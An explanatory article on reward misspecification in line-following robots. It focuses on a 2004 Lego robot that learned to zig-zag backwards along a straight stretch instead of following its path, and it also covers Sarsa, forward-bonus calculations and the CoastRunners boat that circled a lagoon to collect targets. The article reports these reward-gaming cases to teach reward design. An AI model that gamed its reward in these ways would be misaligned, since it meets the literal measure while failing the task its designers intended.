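# Reward failures in line-following robots: how learned behaviour departs from the designer's intent

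## How does a robot learn to follow a line from rewards?

A line-following robot is a small wheeled vehicle that steers itself along a stripe on the floor, usually black tape on a white surface. It is a common first project in robotics courses, and larger vehicles that follow marked paths carry goods around warehouses. A programmer can write the steering rule by hand or have the robot learn it through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that lead to the highest total reward. The designer writes the rule that computes the reward.

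A well-known weakness of learning from rewards is that a robot can collect plenty of reward without doing the job its designer intended. *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes one of the clearest examples, a line-following Lego robot that ran a learning algorithm on board and ended up driving back and forth on a straight stretch instead of travelling along its path. Understanding how this can happen requires some knowledge of the robot's hardware and the calculations involved in learning.

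### The robot and the rule that learning replaces

*LineMaster Pro* (Shahi, Shah and Akib, 2026) describes a line follower built from $28.50 worth of parts. Two motors drive a wheel each, a steel ball supports the rest of the weight, and two infrared sensors point at the floor from a height of 2.5 millimetres. Each sensor emits infrared light and measures how much is reflected, which is much less over black tape than over a white floor. The program reduces each reading to a single bit, line or no line, by comparing it with a threshold halfway between the average readings over white and black. The robot steers by running its wheels at different speeds, turning right when the left wheel is faster.

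A robot can follow a line crudely with one light sensor. Townsend (2006), in *Machine Learning with a Lego Mindstorms Robot*, describes the sample program from a Lego school kit, which follows the line's right-hand edge. Her sensor read about 39 over the black line and 50 over white paper, and the program used a fixed threshold of 42 to tell them apart. Over black, the program runs only the left tread, which turns the robot right, towards the edge. Over white, it runs only the right tread, which turns the robot left, back towards the edge. The robot therefore weaves along the edge without straying far from it.

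Better controllers scale the correction to the error. A row of sensors lets the program estimate how far the robot is off centre. *Autonomous Multi-Robot Infrastructure for AI-Enabled Healthcare Delivery and Diagnostics* (2025), for example, numbers the sensor positions from −2 to +2 and averages the numbers of the sensors that detect the line. A proportional controller adjusts the wheel speeds in proportion to this error, and a PID controller adds terms for the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. At 0.4 metres a second, Shahi and colleagues' robot strayed an average of 2.08 centimetres from the centre of the line with on-off steering and 1.18 centimetres with PID steering.

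The constants are hard to choose. Saadatmand, Azizi and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Control of a Line Follower Robot Using a Q-Learning Controller*, point out that friction and motor characteristics are hard to model, so builders usually tune by trial and error and reprogram the chip each time. They had a learning algorithm find the steering rule instead, which improved the score only slightly. In the best of five tries on a complicated physical track, their best learned controller scored 518.95 and the proportional one 516.32, while two learned controllers with a coarser choice of motor speeds scored only about 433. On this evidence, a line follower hardly needs reinforcement learning, but it is useful for studying rewards because the right behaviour is obvious and wrong behaviour is therefore easy to spot.

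### States, actions and rewards

Townsend's robot learned through supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct answer. An operator watched every small step and pressed a touch sensor whenever the robot turned the wrong way. The robot learned the rule after about 22 mistakes on average. In reinforcement learning, nobody marks each turn as right or wrong. The robot receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm has to work out from many such rewards which actions were responsible for them.

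The state is the information the robot acts on. Two sensors that each detect line or no line give four possible states. The actions are the moves the robot can make, which in the simplest version are left, straight and right. Martínez-Tenor, Fernández-Madrigal and Cruz-Martín, in *LEGO© MINDSTORMS NXT AND Q-LEARNING*, mention an earlier Lego line follower with four states and three actions. Sekhar, Shanthi and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Implementation of an Autonomous Line-Following Mobile Robot Using Q-Learning*, used a camera on a simulated robot. Their program measures how far the line is from the middle of the image, as an offset between −1 and 1, and divides that range into a few intervals. Seven intervals with seven actions gave the best compromise between precision and learning speed.

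The reward is 1 − 2|offset|. It is 1 when the line is at the centre of the image, 0.5 at an offset of a quarter, 0 at a half, and −1 at the edge. If the robot loses the line altogether, it receives −10 and the episode ends, meaning the attempt stops and the robot goes back to the start.

A single reward matters less than the return, the total collected over time, usually with later rewards counted for less:

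G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to at most 10, however long the robot keeps going; with γ = 0.99, the limit is 100. How much a reward shrinks per second of delay depends on how often the robot acts. The simulated robot of Sekhar and colleagues makes about 20 decisions a second. At that rate, a γ of 0.9 would shrink a reward one second away to 12% of its value and a reward two seconds away to between 1 and 2%. A γ of 0.99, the value Saadatmand and colleagues chose, would leave 82% after one second and 37% after five.

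A policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. The kit's threshold program is a policy, and so is whatever a robot learns. To find a good policy, the robot has to explore by sometimes taking an action other than the one that currently looks best. Otherwise it will settle on the first action that earned a reward. The usual method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and the best-looking action the rest of the time. Martínez-Tenor and colleagues fixed ε at 30% for a Lego robot that learned to wander about an enclosure, whereas Sekhar's group lowered theirs as training went on. A robot that never stops exploring keeps making random mistakes, which Saadatmand's group blamed for the weaker late scores of their ε-greedy controller.

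### The Sarsa update

Sarsa is among the simplest algorithms that put these pieces together, and it is the one that Vamplew used. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s,a), for every pair of state and action. The entry is an estimate of the return the robot will get if it takes action a in state s and carries on with its present policy afterwards. At every step the program corrects one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

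The robot was in state s, took action a, received reward r, arrived in state s′ and chose its next action a′. These letters, in order, give the algorithm its name. The discount factor is again γ. The sum r + γQ(s′,a′) is a new estimate of the return, combining the reward just received with the table's current estimate of the rewards that follow. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that error added to the old estimate in the table.

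Take a robot whose two sensors sit close enough together that both detect black when it is centred. Its reward is 1 if both detect black and 0 otherwise. It has drifted right, so only the left sensor is over the line, and it steers left. Now both sensors are over black, so r = 1, and the next action will be straight ahead. Suppose the table held 2.0 for steering left in the old state and 5.0 for driving straight in the new one, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Then:

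- fresh estimate: 1 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.5
- error: 5.5 − 2.0 = 3.5
- new entry: 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35

Repeating the same experience a second time would raise the entry to 2.665, if the 5.0 did not change. With a learning rate of 0.02, which Martínez-Tenor's group settled on, the first correction would raise the entry to only 2.07. This kind of learning is slow and needs many repetitions of each situation.

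Suppose instead that the robot is exploring and its next action is a random hard right, with an entry of only 1.0. The fresh estimate falls to 1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.9, and the entry for steering left drops to 1.99, even though steering left was a good move. Sarsa thus lowers its estimates for actions that lead up to random mistakes. Q-learning, a closely related method that both the Sekhar and the Saadatmand groups used, replaces Q(s′,a′) with the highest entry for the new state, and would have used 5.0 in either case.

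This difference can change which policy looks best. The textbook section *13.7 On-Policy Learning* gives an example with a dangerous state near the shortest route. When 20% of actions are random, Sarsa learns a higher value for going right at the start (9.27) than for going up (7.90). When 10% are random, going up has the higher value, 13.95 compared with 13.04 for going right.

The reward enters the update only as r, and no term represents the path or completing it. What the designer wants can therefore affect the table only through r or through the choice of states and actions.

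### Task, reward and behaviour

It helps to distinguish the intended task, the written reward and the learned behaviour. The intended task is what the designer wants the robot to do, which here is to travel along the path, including its curves. The written reward is a formula that turns sensor readings or other measurements into a number. The learned behaviour is what the robot does after training. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the word "specification" for conveying to a learning system what its designers want, and notes that for many tasks this intention is hard to capture in precise mathematical language. Line following seems like it should be an easy task to specify.

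The reward in the Sekhar paper depends on how well the robot is centred on the line, not on how far it travels. A robot parked on the middle of the line is rewarded as much as one that stays centred while driving round the track. The robot keeps moving only because of the actions available to it. Each action speeds up one wheel and slows the other by the same amount, so their average speed never changes. If the robot also had a "stop" action, it could stand still on the centre of the line and receive the maximum reward of 1 per step.

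Martínez-Tenor's group wanted a physical robot to wander around a 70-centimetre enclosure and avoid obstacles. They based the reward on how far both wheels turned forward, expecting that a blocked robot would stop earning it. In preliminary tests, however, a robot that had hit a fixed obstacle was very likely to keep turning both wheels, slipping on the floor and still collecting reward. The group added penalties for pressed bumpers and cancelled the wheel reward during collisions.

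Saadatmand's group made such gaps easier to detect by judging the robot on a separate score from the reward it learned from. The reward combined steering error and speed, while the score gave ten points for each completed segment of line, less a penalty for time. A robot that earned a high reward without progressing along the line would score badly.

### What a floor sensor can measure

Designers who leave distance out of a line-following reward do so mostly because of the sensors. A sensor over black tape gives the same reading from the first straight to the last curve. A robot that acts on this reading alone cannot tell these places apart, so its policy has to treat them alike. Researchers call this partial observability, meaning that the learner's sensors do not measure everything that matters, such as its place on the track.

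A robot's sensor readings may not even show whether it is on the line. The $28.50 robot's two sensors sit 3 centimetres apart and the tape is 2 centimetres wide, so both sensors are over white floor whether the robot is perfectly centred or has lost the line completely. The program therefore remembers the last known error and keeps steering by it, starting a search only after more than ten blank readings in a row, or about half a second. This memory helps when the readings are briefly ambiguous, but it isn't enough to identify which curve the robot is in.

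The two infrared sensors that measure position relative to the line, by contrast, account for only $2 of the parts bill, so designers tend to reward what they measure. A student exercise from e-Yantra describes its reward function as "how good the latest reading is". In *CRoSS* (2026), a suite of simulated robot tasks, the line-following part of the reward peaks when the left edge of the line is in the middle of the camera image and falls linearly towards the sides. If the edge disappears from view, the robot gets −1 and the episode ends. The rest of the reward concerns switching on the correct lamp and doesn't depend on distance either.

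Distance is harder to measure. Wheel sensors count rotations, but wheels slip, as the robot in the enclosure showed. The simulated track in the Sekhar paper has a sensor at the starting point that registers a completed lap, and a reward for that event alone would match the intended task much more closely. But an untrained robot would learn almost nothing from it, because a robot that steers at random almost never completes a lap. Even if a robot could complete laps, the reward would be heavily discounted. If a lap took a minute at 20 decisions a second, a γ of 0.99 would reduce the reward's value at the start of the lap to about six millionths of its full value.

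A reward for being on the line arrives at every step, so the robot gets feedback within the first second. Adding frequent rewards like this to speed up learning is called reward shaping, but the added rewards can change which behaviour scores best.

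## What did the 2004 Lego robot learn to do instead?

Vamplew's robot earned a frequent reward of this kind for staying on its path. He wanted to know whether Lego Mindstorms, a kit of bricks, motors, sensors and a small programmable computer, was suitable for teaching reinforcement learning, and had not set out to study faulty rewards. Universities already used the kit widely because it was cheap and easy to work with. Students on a course that Michael Littman taught in 1999 had used Lego robots to show what they had learned about several methods, including reinforcement learning. But most courses built around the kit taught students to program robots that react to their sensors in fixed ways.

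Vamplew presented the work in Hobart in November 2004, at a conference on artificial intelligence in science and technology. The University of Tasmania filed the six-page paper under intelligent robotics and listed its objective as education and training. That description would not have attracted readers interested in misspecified rewards, under which some unwanted behaviour scores at least as well as the intended one.

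### Two tasks on one small computer

Vamplew ran Sarsa on the robot itself, which chose its actions, computed its rewards and updated its table without a desktop computer. This was practical because four sensor states and three actions require a table of only twelve entries. But the rewards could use only information from the robot's sensors and program, which later limited how Vamplew could repair the reward function.

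Vamplew gave the robot two learning tasks and got different results on them. His abstract does not identify the tasks or report training times or scores. It mentions only that the paper discusses the reasons for the difference and several issues that affect the Lego kit's suitability for teaching or experiments. Path following may have been the task that went worse, but the abstract does not confirm this. The details of what the robot did on its path come from later accounts, one of which Vamplew supplied himself.

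The robot learned to reverse along a straight section of the track by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the path forward around a curve. It had three actions (turn left, turn right and move forward) and earned reward for staying on the track. This account is an entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna maintains.

### Reversing without a reverse action

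Vamplew expected the robot to drive forward and follow the turns of the path. According to one later account, he expected this because none of the three actions left the robot motionless. The robot could not park on the line, so following the path seems to be the only way it could keep moving without leaving it.

This reasoning works for single actions but not for sequences, because two moves that each shift the robot can cancel out or add up to a move that isn't on the list. Whether they do depends on how the robot turns.

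Take a robot with two driven wheels a distance w apart. If the left wheel runs at speed v_L and the right wheel at speed v_R, the point midway between them moves forward at the average of the two speeds, and the robot turns left at a rate set by their difference:

forward speed = (v_L + v_R) / 2

turning rate = (v_R − v_L) / w

A right turn mirrors a left turn, with the two wheel speeds swapped. If the robot turns left and then right for the same length of time, the changes of direction cancel and it faces the way it started. Its midpoint has still moved, because the average wheel speed is the same in both turns.

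| Wheels during a left turn | Midpoint during the turn | After a left turn and an equal right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Right wheel forward, left wheel stopped | Moves forward | The robot is further ahead |
| Right wheel forward, left wheel backward at the same speed | Stays in place | The robot is back where it began |
| Right wheel stopped, left wheel backward | Moves backward | The robot is further back |

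The Lego school program that Townsend describes turns the robot in the first way, by running one tread forward at a time, so alternating left and right turns would still move it forward. A robot that turns in the second way can stay in one spot by alternating turns, even though it has no stop action. Only the third way lets the robot move backward by alternating turns, even though reverse is not one of its listed actions.

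The later accounts do not give Vamplew's motor settings. One of them calls the two alternating moves "composite actions", which suggests that each turn combined more than one motor command. Since the robot travelled backwards overall, its wheels must have moved backward more than forward during the turns, unless slipping contributed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot's wheels are 10 centimetres apart, each runs at 10 centimetres a second, and every action lasts a fifth of a second. A left turn made by reversing the left wheel rolls that wheel back 2 centimetres, which turns the robot about 11 degrees and moves its midpoint back about 1 centimetre. A right turn made by reversing the right wheel then straightens the robot and moves it back about another centimetre. A forward action moves it 2 centimetres ahead. On a straight 50 centimetres long, the robot would therefore need 25 actions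 to drive to one end and about 50 to zig-zag back, which fits the accounts that describe the backward zig-zag as slow.

The trick also works better on straight sections of the path than on curves. Turning equally to either side keeps the robot roughly parallel to a straight line. To stay on a curved path, it would have to turn more in one direction than the other, and by the right amount.

### Did the robot only reverse, or go back and forth?

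The accounts agree on the three actions, the reward for staying on the path, the straight section and the backward zig-zag. They differ on what the robot did after reversing. Vamplew's entry in the list mentions only the reversing. Another account says the robot went back and forth on the first, straight part of the path, and a later revision changed the wording to say that it repeatedly traversed that part.

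These versions are compatible. A robot that only reversed would eventually reach the end of the straight and run off the path or back into a curve. To keep collecting reward from the same stretch, it would have to drive forward again, which the forward action made easy. Alternatively, if each attempt ended after a fixed time and someone then put the robot back at its starting place, "repeatedly traversing" could mean that it reversed along the straight once per attempt. No account mentions attempts of this kind, so driving forward and zig-zagging back is the more likely reading.

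The revision also dropped the remark that no action kept the robot motionless, and says only that the robot could go forward, left or right. This omission makes Vamplew's expectation look as if he never considered that the robot might do anything but drive along, when he appears to have ruled out parking and missed a subtler possibility.

Vamplew's entry deserves the most weight on the robot's behaviour because Vamplew ran the experiment. But it is a single sentence and doesn't mention the repair, so the other account is the only evidence for that.

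### Why Vamplew rewarded the forward action

The obvious repair is a progress reward, which is based on the distance the robot gains along the path. Computing it requires the robot's position along the path before and after each step. According to the account that covers the repair, the robot's limited sensors made a reward based purely on its position infeasible.

"Position" here has to mean position along the path, since the original reward already depended on whether the robot was on the track. A floor sensor gives the same reading at the start of a straight as at its end. The robot could estimate its progress by counting wheel rotations, but slipping wheels would add errors, and nothing on a plain line would correct them. A camera above the track could measure progress directly, but the robot would then depend on outside equipment for its reward, which would take away much of the appeal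 of a cheap kit that learns on its own.

Vamplew instead added a reward for moving forward. This is an action reward, which is given for choosing a particular action whatever its result. It requires no sensor, because the program itself chooses the action. The robot was then rewarded both for being on the path and for the forward command, so a forward step on the path brought a larger reward than a turn on the path.

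A robot receives an action reward for choosing a command, even if the command fails to move it. If it were pressed against an obstacle, it would still collect the extra reward each time it chose to go forward, much as the robot in Martínez-Tenor's enclosure went on earning reward while its wheels slipped. This may not have mattered on a clear floor with a painted line. The later accounts describe the repair Vamplew chose, but they don't report the size of the extra reward, any scores from after the change, or whether the robot went on to complete the whole path, so it is unclear how well the repair worked.

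### From a teaching paper to a standard example

The robot reached a wider audience in 2018. Vamplew, Richard Dazeley and three other colleagues mentioned it in one sentence of an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, in which they proposed that AI systems should pursue several objectives rather than one. That April, Krakovna published her list, which began with 30 examples. She drew them from collections by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and invited readers to submit more through an online form. By the time Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind (2020), published an article on the subject, the list had grown to around 60 examples.

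*Specification Gaming Examples* defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call this reward hacking when the objective is a reward. Each row of the list has a short description, the original authors and source, and the name of the person who passed the example on. Vamplew himself passed on the Lego robot example, and its row has no video.

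Most of the other rows concern simulations, video games and software. Some of those cases depend on a bug. In one from 1998, a program that evolved ways of landing aircraft got a perfect score by producing forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and treated them as zero. Other cases involve no malfunction. A program that repaired software had to get a sorting routine to produce ordered output, and it made the routine return an empty list, which counts as sorted. The Lego robot's case resembles the sorting routine's, because no account mentions a faulty sensor or a programming error, and the robot really was on the path when it collected its reward.

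The reward was only partly at fault. DeepMind counts the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of specifying a task, along with the design of the main reward. The permitted actions should count too, because if Vamplew's robot had turned by running one wheel forward at a time, it could not have zig-zagged backwards, even with the same reward.

DeepMind also places unwanted tricks on a spectrum with welcome discoveries, and concedes that there is no objective way to separate them. Its example of a welcome discovery is Move 37, which surprised human experts when its program AlphaGo played it in the second Go game against the champion Lee Sedol. The Lego robot's zig-zag was also inventive, because it let the robot reverse without a reverse action. If Vamplew had wanted a robot that could back out of a dead end, he might have reported the zig-zag as a success.

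The list shows that failures of this kind happen in many different systems, but not how often. Contributors send in failures, Krakovna keeps those that fit the definition, and nobody counts the rewards that worked as intended. The sources also vary in quality. The robot's row cites a refereed paper, but another row cites a YouTube video. That row describes a simulated creature that was supposed to cling to a ceiling and instead escaped through a bug in the physics engine.

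Krakovna has found the list useful for answering people who hear about one such case and tend to say that the designer could simply close the loophole. She argues that this reply looks much less convincing after 50 cases, since a loophole that is obvious in hindsight was usually not obvious beforehand. The number of cases is better evidence that loopholes are hard to foresee than that repairs don't scale, because many designers did fix their particular problem once they had seen it. Vamplew fixed his by adding just one extra reward, but he had only three actions to consider and still learned of the problem by watching the robot.

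## Why did driving back and forth pay as well as following the path?

As far as the accounts show, Vamplew's original reward depended only on whether the robot was on its path. A robot that never left the path therefore earned the maximum at every step, wherever it was on the path and whichever way it was heading. Following the curves could earn no more than that. An example with invented numbers shows how large a reward for driving forward would have to be to change the result.

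### The reward for each step

Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step on the line and 0 for every step off it. The back-and-forth policy drives forward along a straight stretch, zig-zags back and starts again. It never leaves the line, so it averages 1 per step. The lap policy follows the whole path but overshoots some curves and is off the line for one step in ten, so it averages 0.9. A robot that learns to maximise this reward should drive back and forth.

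Better cornering would not make following the path the more rewarding choice, because even a lap policy with perfect cornering earns 1.0, the same as driving back and forth. The reward therefore doesn't indicate which of the two behaviours the designer wants, and the robot's choice depends on arbitrary details such as the starting values in its table.

Following the path pays as well as driving back and forth only if the robot follows it perfectly. A robot that is still learning to corner does it badly, so its laps earn less. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a written reward and a true reward "hackable" if, for some pair of policies, the written reward favours one and the true reward favours the other. Here, the written reward favours driving back and forth over a lap policy that is on the line 95% of the time, while the true reward favours the lap policy. The label doesn't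 show how serious the fault is, because the same paper finds that every non-trivial pair of rewards is hackable if policies may choose their actions at random with any probabilities.

Random exploration further favours driving back and forth over following the path. A stray turn is easy to correct on a straight, but on a curve it is more likely to make the robot lose the line. Sarsa's estimates include the reward lost to these mistakes, so laps would be less rewarding while the robot explored, even if it could corner perfectly without exploring.

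Averages also don't show when rewards arrive, which matters if the robot discounts later ones. Suppose the path alternates between 40 steps of straight and 10 steps of curve, and the lap policy is off the line for half of each curve. With γ = 0.9, driving back and forth has a return of 10 from anywhere on the straight. The lap policy has a return of about 9.95 from the start of the straight but only 6.7 from the start of a curve. The two policies therefore have similar returns until the robot nears the curve, where turning back has a much higher return.

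Some designers end the attempt when the robot loses the line, as *CRoSS* does with a final line-following reward of −1. This rule is meant to keep the robot on the line, but in this example it would further discourage the robot from taking curves. With γ = 0.99, staying on the straight has a return of 100. If the next curve has a 10% chance of making the robot lose the line at once, the lap policy's return is at most 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1) = 89.9, even before counting the risk from later curves.

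### How large should the forward bonus be?

Vamplew's fix was to add a bonus, b, for choosing the forward action. Its effect depends on how often each policy drives forward. Suppose the back-and-forth policy drives forward on only 20% of its steps, because zig-zagging back is slow, and the lap policy does so on 70%, because it spends the rest steering. The bonus also creates an incentive to drive straight ahead regardless of the line. Suppose a policy that does this is on the line for 30% of its steps.

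| Policy | Average reward | b = 0.1 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back and forth | 1 + 0.2b | **1.02** | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Laps | 0.9 + 0.7b | 0.97 | **1.6** | 3.0 |
| Straight ahead regardless | 0.3 + b | 0.4 | 1.3 | **3.3** |

If the bonus is b, laps earn more reward than driving back and forth when 0.9 + 0.7b > 1 + 0.2b, which means b > 0.2. They earn more than driving straight ahead when 0.9 + 0.7b > 0.3 + b, which means b < 2. The designer therefore gets the intended behaviour only with a bonus between 0.2 and 2.

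The designer doesn't know these percentages before the robot has learned anything, and the range can vanish. The lower limit is the back-and-forth policy's advantage in staying on the line (0.1) divided by the lap policy's advantage in driving forward (0.5). If the zig-zag were twice as fast as driving forward, the back-and-forth policy would spend two-thirds of its steps going forward. The lap policy's advantage in driving forward would then shrink to about 0.03, and the lower limit would rise to 3. That is above the upper limit of 2, so no bonus would make laps the best of the three.

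*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty rewards into categories, two of which fit here. "Misweighting" means the reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance, much as a bonus of 0.1 or 3 does. "Incorrect ontology" means the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as a forward command in place of progress along the path. Adjusting b can fix the weighting, but the robot still earns its bonus for the command rather than for progress.

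Driving forward is a means of getting round the path, but the bonus rewards it as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that even slightly confusing the two can be disastrous. It proves this for a constructed example in which an algorithm infers the reward from human choices that reflect both how good a state is in itself and how useful it is for reaching later rewards. The confusion does less harm in the line follower. A bonus below 0.2 fails to stop the robot driving back and forth but does no further harm, and only a bonus above 2 makes driving off the path the best policy.

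The designer can remove that danger by giving the bonus only when the robot is on the line. Suppose the 10% of the lap policy's steps that are off the line are all forward steps that overshoot a curve. The lap policy then earns the bonus on 60% of its steps, and its average reward becomes 0.9 + 0.6b. The back-and-forth policy still earns 1 + 0.2b, and driving straight ahead now earns only 0.3 + 0.3b. Laps beat driving straight ahead for any bonus size, so the upper limit disappears. They beat driving back and forth when 0.4b > 0.1, so the lower limit rises slightly, to 0.25.

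These limits hold only for the three policies in the comparison. A robot that turns on the spot, 23 degrees per step, could turn round at each end of a straight in eight steps and drive forward in both directions. If the straight takes 25 forward steps to cover, about 76% of the robot's steps would be forward steps on the line. Even if it earned nothing while turning, it would average 0.76 + 0.76b, which is more than the lap policy earns once b exceeds about 0.9. So b has an upper limit again, because of a policy the designer hadn't considered.

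### Why the missing reverse action was no safeguard

Vamplew seems to have expected the robot to progress along the path because no single action was meant to stop or reverse it. But successive movements can cancel out, just as someone who can only step left or right can spend all day within the same metre of floor.

A robot can do much the same. With the wheel spacing and speeds assumed earlier for the zig-zag, the sequence left, right, forward, right, left, forward moves it back 4 centimetres and ahead 4 centimetres, leaving it less than a millimetre from where it began and facing the same way. It moves at every step and earns the full reward each time for being on the line, but over any longer period it makes almost no progress.

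Three actions make 9 possible sequences of two steps, 729 of six and 59,049 of ten, so a designer who checks each action separately has checked very little of what the robot can do. The learning algorithm doesn't search these sequences systematically either, but it also doesn't favour the ones a designer would consider sensible. If turning left and then right keeps the robot on the line, the table entries for both turns will rise even if the designer never thought of combining them.

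*Expectation Alignment* (2024) treats this kind of mistake as central to misspecified rewards. People choose a reward they believe will produce the behaviour they want, and that belief depends on what they think the robot can do and how they think it will respond. The paper also describes a worse case, in which a person misunderstands how some buttons work so badly that any reward they would accept as correct leads to the wrong outcome. The Lego robot's problem was milder because watching the robot was enough to correct the mistaken belief, and a different reward was then easy to think of.

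### What neither the robot nor the reward could detect

Because of partial observability, neither the robot's table nor its reward distinguished new parts of the path from parts the robot had already covered, so the tenth trip along the straight section earned as much reward as the first.

Driving back and forth earned as much reward as following the path because the reward didn't measure the difference between them. If the robot had known exactly where it was, it could have learned a separate action for every centimetre of the path, but under the same reward, driving back and forth would still have earned 1.0 per step. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a reward is unaffected by any outcome it doesn't measure. Better sensors help only if the designer uses them in the reward.

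A camera above the track could instead measure progress for the reward, while the robot still sensed only the floor. The reward would add 1 for each forward step of 2 centimetres and subtract 0.5 for each centimetre lost in a turn. Even without information about its position, the robot would tend to receive 2 for going forward on the line and only 0.5 for reversing by zig-zag. Sarsa could learn from this difference without knowledge of the track, because its table records the average result of an action in each sensor state.

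The robot's limited view can still make learning harder. A drift to the right on a straight and the start of a left-hand curve may give the same reading, so both share the same table entries. If turning left works well in one place and badly in the other, the entry for turning left settles between the two values. A robot might therefore fail at curves even under a reward that favours laps.

### Was the reward at fault, or the learning?

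A robot that drives back and forth may have found the best policy for its reward, in which case the designer should change the reward. It may instead be stuck on a poor policy because it hasn't found a better one, and more training or exploration might be enough to fix that.

The designer can tell these cases apart by running both policies and comparing their returns. The designer writes a lap policy by hand, using only the actions and sensors available to the robot, and runs it with learning switched off while the program adds up the rewards. The robot then runs its learned policy from the same starting place for the same number of steps. If the learned policy's return is at least as high as the lap policy's, the reward is misspecified, and a better learning algorithm would only find the unwanted behaviour more reliably. If the lap policy's return is higher, the robot has failed to learn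 the behaviour its reward favours.

With a bonus of 0.1 in the first version of the example, driving back and forth scores 1.02 and laps score 0.97, so the reward is at fault. With a bonus of 1, laps score 1.6 and driving back and forth scores 1.2, so a robot that still drives back and forth is stuck on the worse behaviour. A robot could easily get stuck this way. Suppose that getting round a curve takes five particular actions in a row, and the robot's table ranks some other action highest at each step. If the robot picks one of its three actions at random on 30% of steps, it has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right action at each step and a one-in-100,000 chance of choosing all five.

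Knox and colleagues recommend a related check. They estimate the return of an observed run that contains the unwanted behaviour, and of the same run changed just enough to remove that behaviour. If the worse run has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole. They add that the term "reward hacking" unfairly blames the learner, which has correctly optimised a flawed measure. That objection is fair when the unwanted behaviour gives the higher return, but a robot that keeps to it despite a lower return hasn't optimised its reward.

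The comparison can mislead if the robot zig-zags clumsily. A clumsy zig-zag might average 0.8 and score less than laps at 0.9, which would suggest that the robot needs more practice. But practice might perfect the zig-zag and raise its score to 1.0. The designer should therefore also test the best version of the unwanted behaviour that anyone can program.

Exploration can also reverse the result. With a bonus of 0.3, laps earn 1.11 and driving back and forth earns 1.06. If random actions knock the lap policy off the line on another tenth of its steps but don't reduce the back-and-forth policy's reward, laps fall to 1.01. Sarsa would then favour driving back and forth while exploring, even though laps would earn more once exploration stopped. The comparison should therefore be run with exploration both on and off.

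A designer who wants to compare more than two policies can use a score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well the ranking of behaviours by return matches a person's ranking:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

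Suppose the designer ranks laps above both alternatives and doesn't compare the alternatives with each other. When the bonus is 1, the reward ranks both pairs correctly and scores 1. When the bonus is 3, it ranks one pair correctly and the other incorrectly, and scores 0. A reward with no bonus also scores 0 if cornering is imperfect. If cornering is perfect, it ranks one pair correctly and ties the other, which gives 1/√2, or about 0.71. This reward would let the robot drive back and forth forever despite its fairly high score, so the designer should look at the individual pairs as well as the score.

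Published papers often omit the returns needed for such comparisons. Knox and colleagues examined eight papers on self-driving cars that used shaped rewards, and only three reported returns. Most compared learned policies on other measures, which made it hard to tell how much of the bad driving came from the reward and how much from imperfect learning.

The accounts of the 2004 robot have the same gap, but they make a faulty reward the more likely explanation. If the robot earned only a fixed reward for being on the path, no policy could earn more than one that stayed on the path throughout. Even without measurements, it follows that driving back and forth would earn at least as much as the best possible laps. This assumes that the original reward had no other terms and that the zig-zag kept the robot on the path. A zig-zag that often swung the sensors off the path could have earned less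 than careful laps.

Vamplew's decision to change the reward suggests that he blamed it too, but the change could have helped even if the reward was not at fault. A bonus for going forward could help a stuck robot by encouraging it to try the forward action more often, so a report that the repaired robot completed its laps would fit both explanations.

The full reward formula and each policy's average reward per step, measured on the original track under the original reward, would show whether the reward was at fault. It was if the zig-zag earned as much as a hand-written lap policy. If the laps earned clearly more, the next step would be to check the learning curve, which shows how the robot's return changed during training. A return that was still rising when training stopped would suggest that the robot needed more time, while a long flat stretch below the lap policy's return would suggest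 that it was stuck.

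## When does an added reward change which behaviour is best?

Vamplew's forward bonus was a form of reward shaping, because it added to the robot's existing task reward. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, traces the idea to Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building up complex behaviour in animals from simple actions. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The owner rewards the dog first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, and later for picking them up. A dog rewarded only for fetching the slippers might never earn a treat, just as an untrained robot rewarded only for completing a lap would almost never earn a reward.

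Extra rewards are safe if they don't change which behaviour is best. Some always meet this condition, but others can fail it badly.

### Was the Lego robot's failure a shaping failure?

The reward for staying on the path was apparently the whole task reward for Vamplew's robot, and Vamplew added the forward bonus only after the robot had begun to zig-zag backwards. The zig-zagging was therefore not a shaping failure in the strict sense, which requires a bad extra reward. People also use the term loosely for a bad task reward, and the path reward does resemble shaping, because it arrives at every step and was supposed to guide the robot towards something else. But a designer can delete a bad extra reward and still have a sound task reward, whereas Vamplew had no sound reward to fall back on.

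OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20% more than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course in the normal way could not have matched that score, so the problem was the reward rather than the learning.

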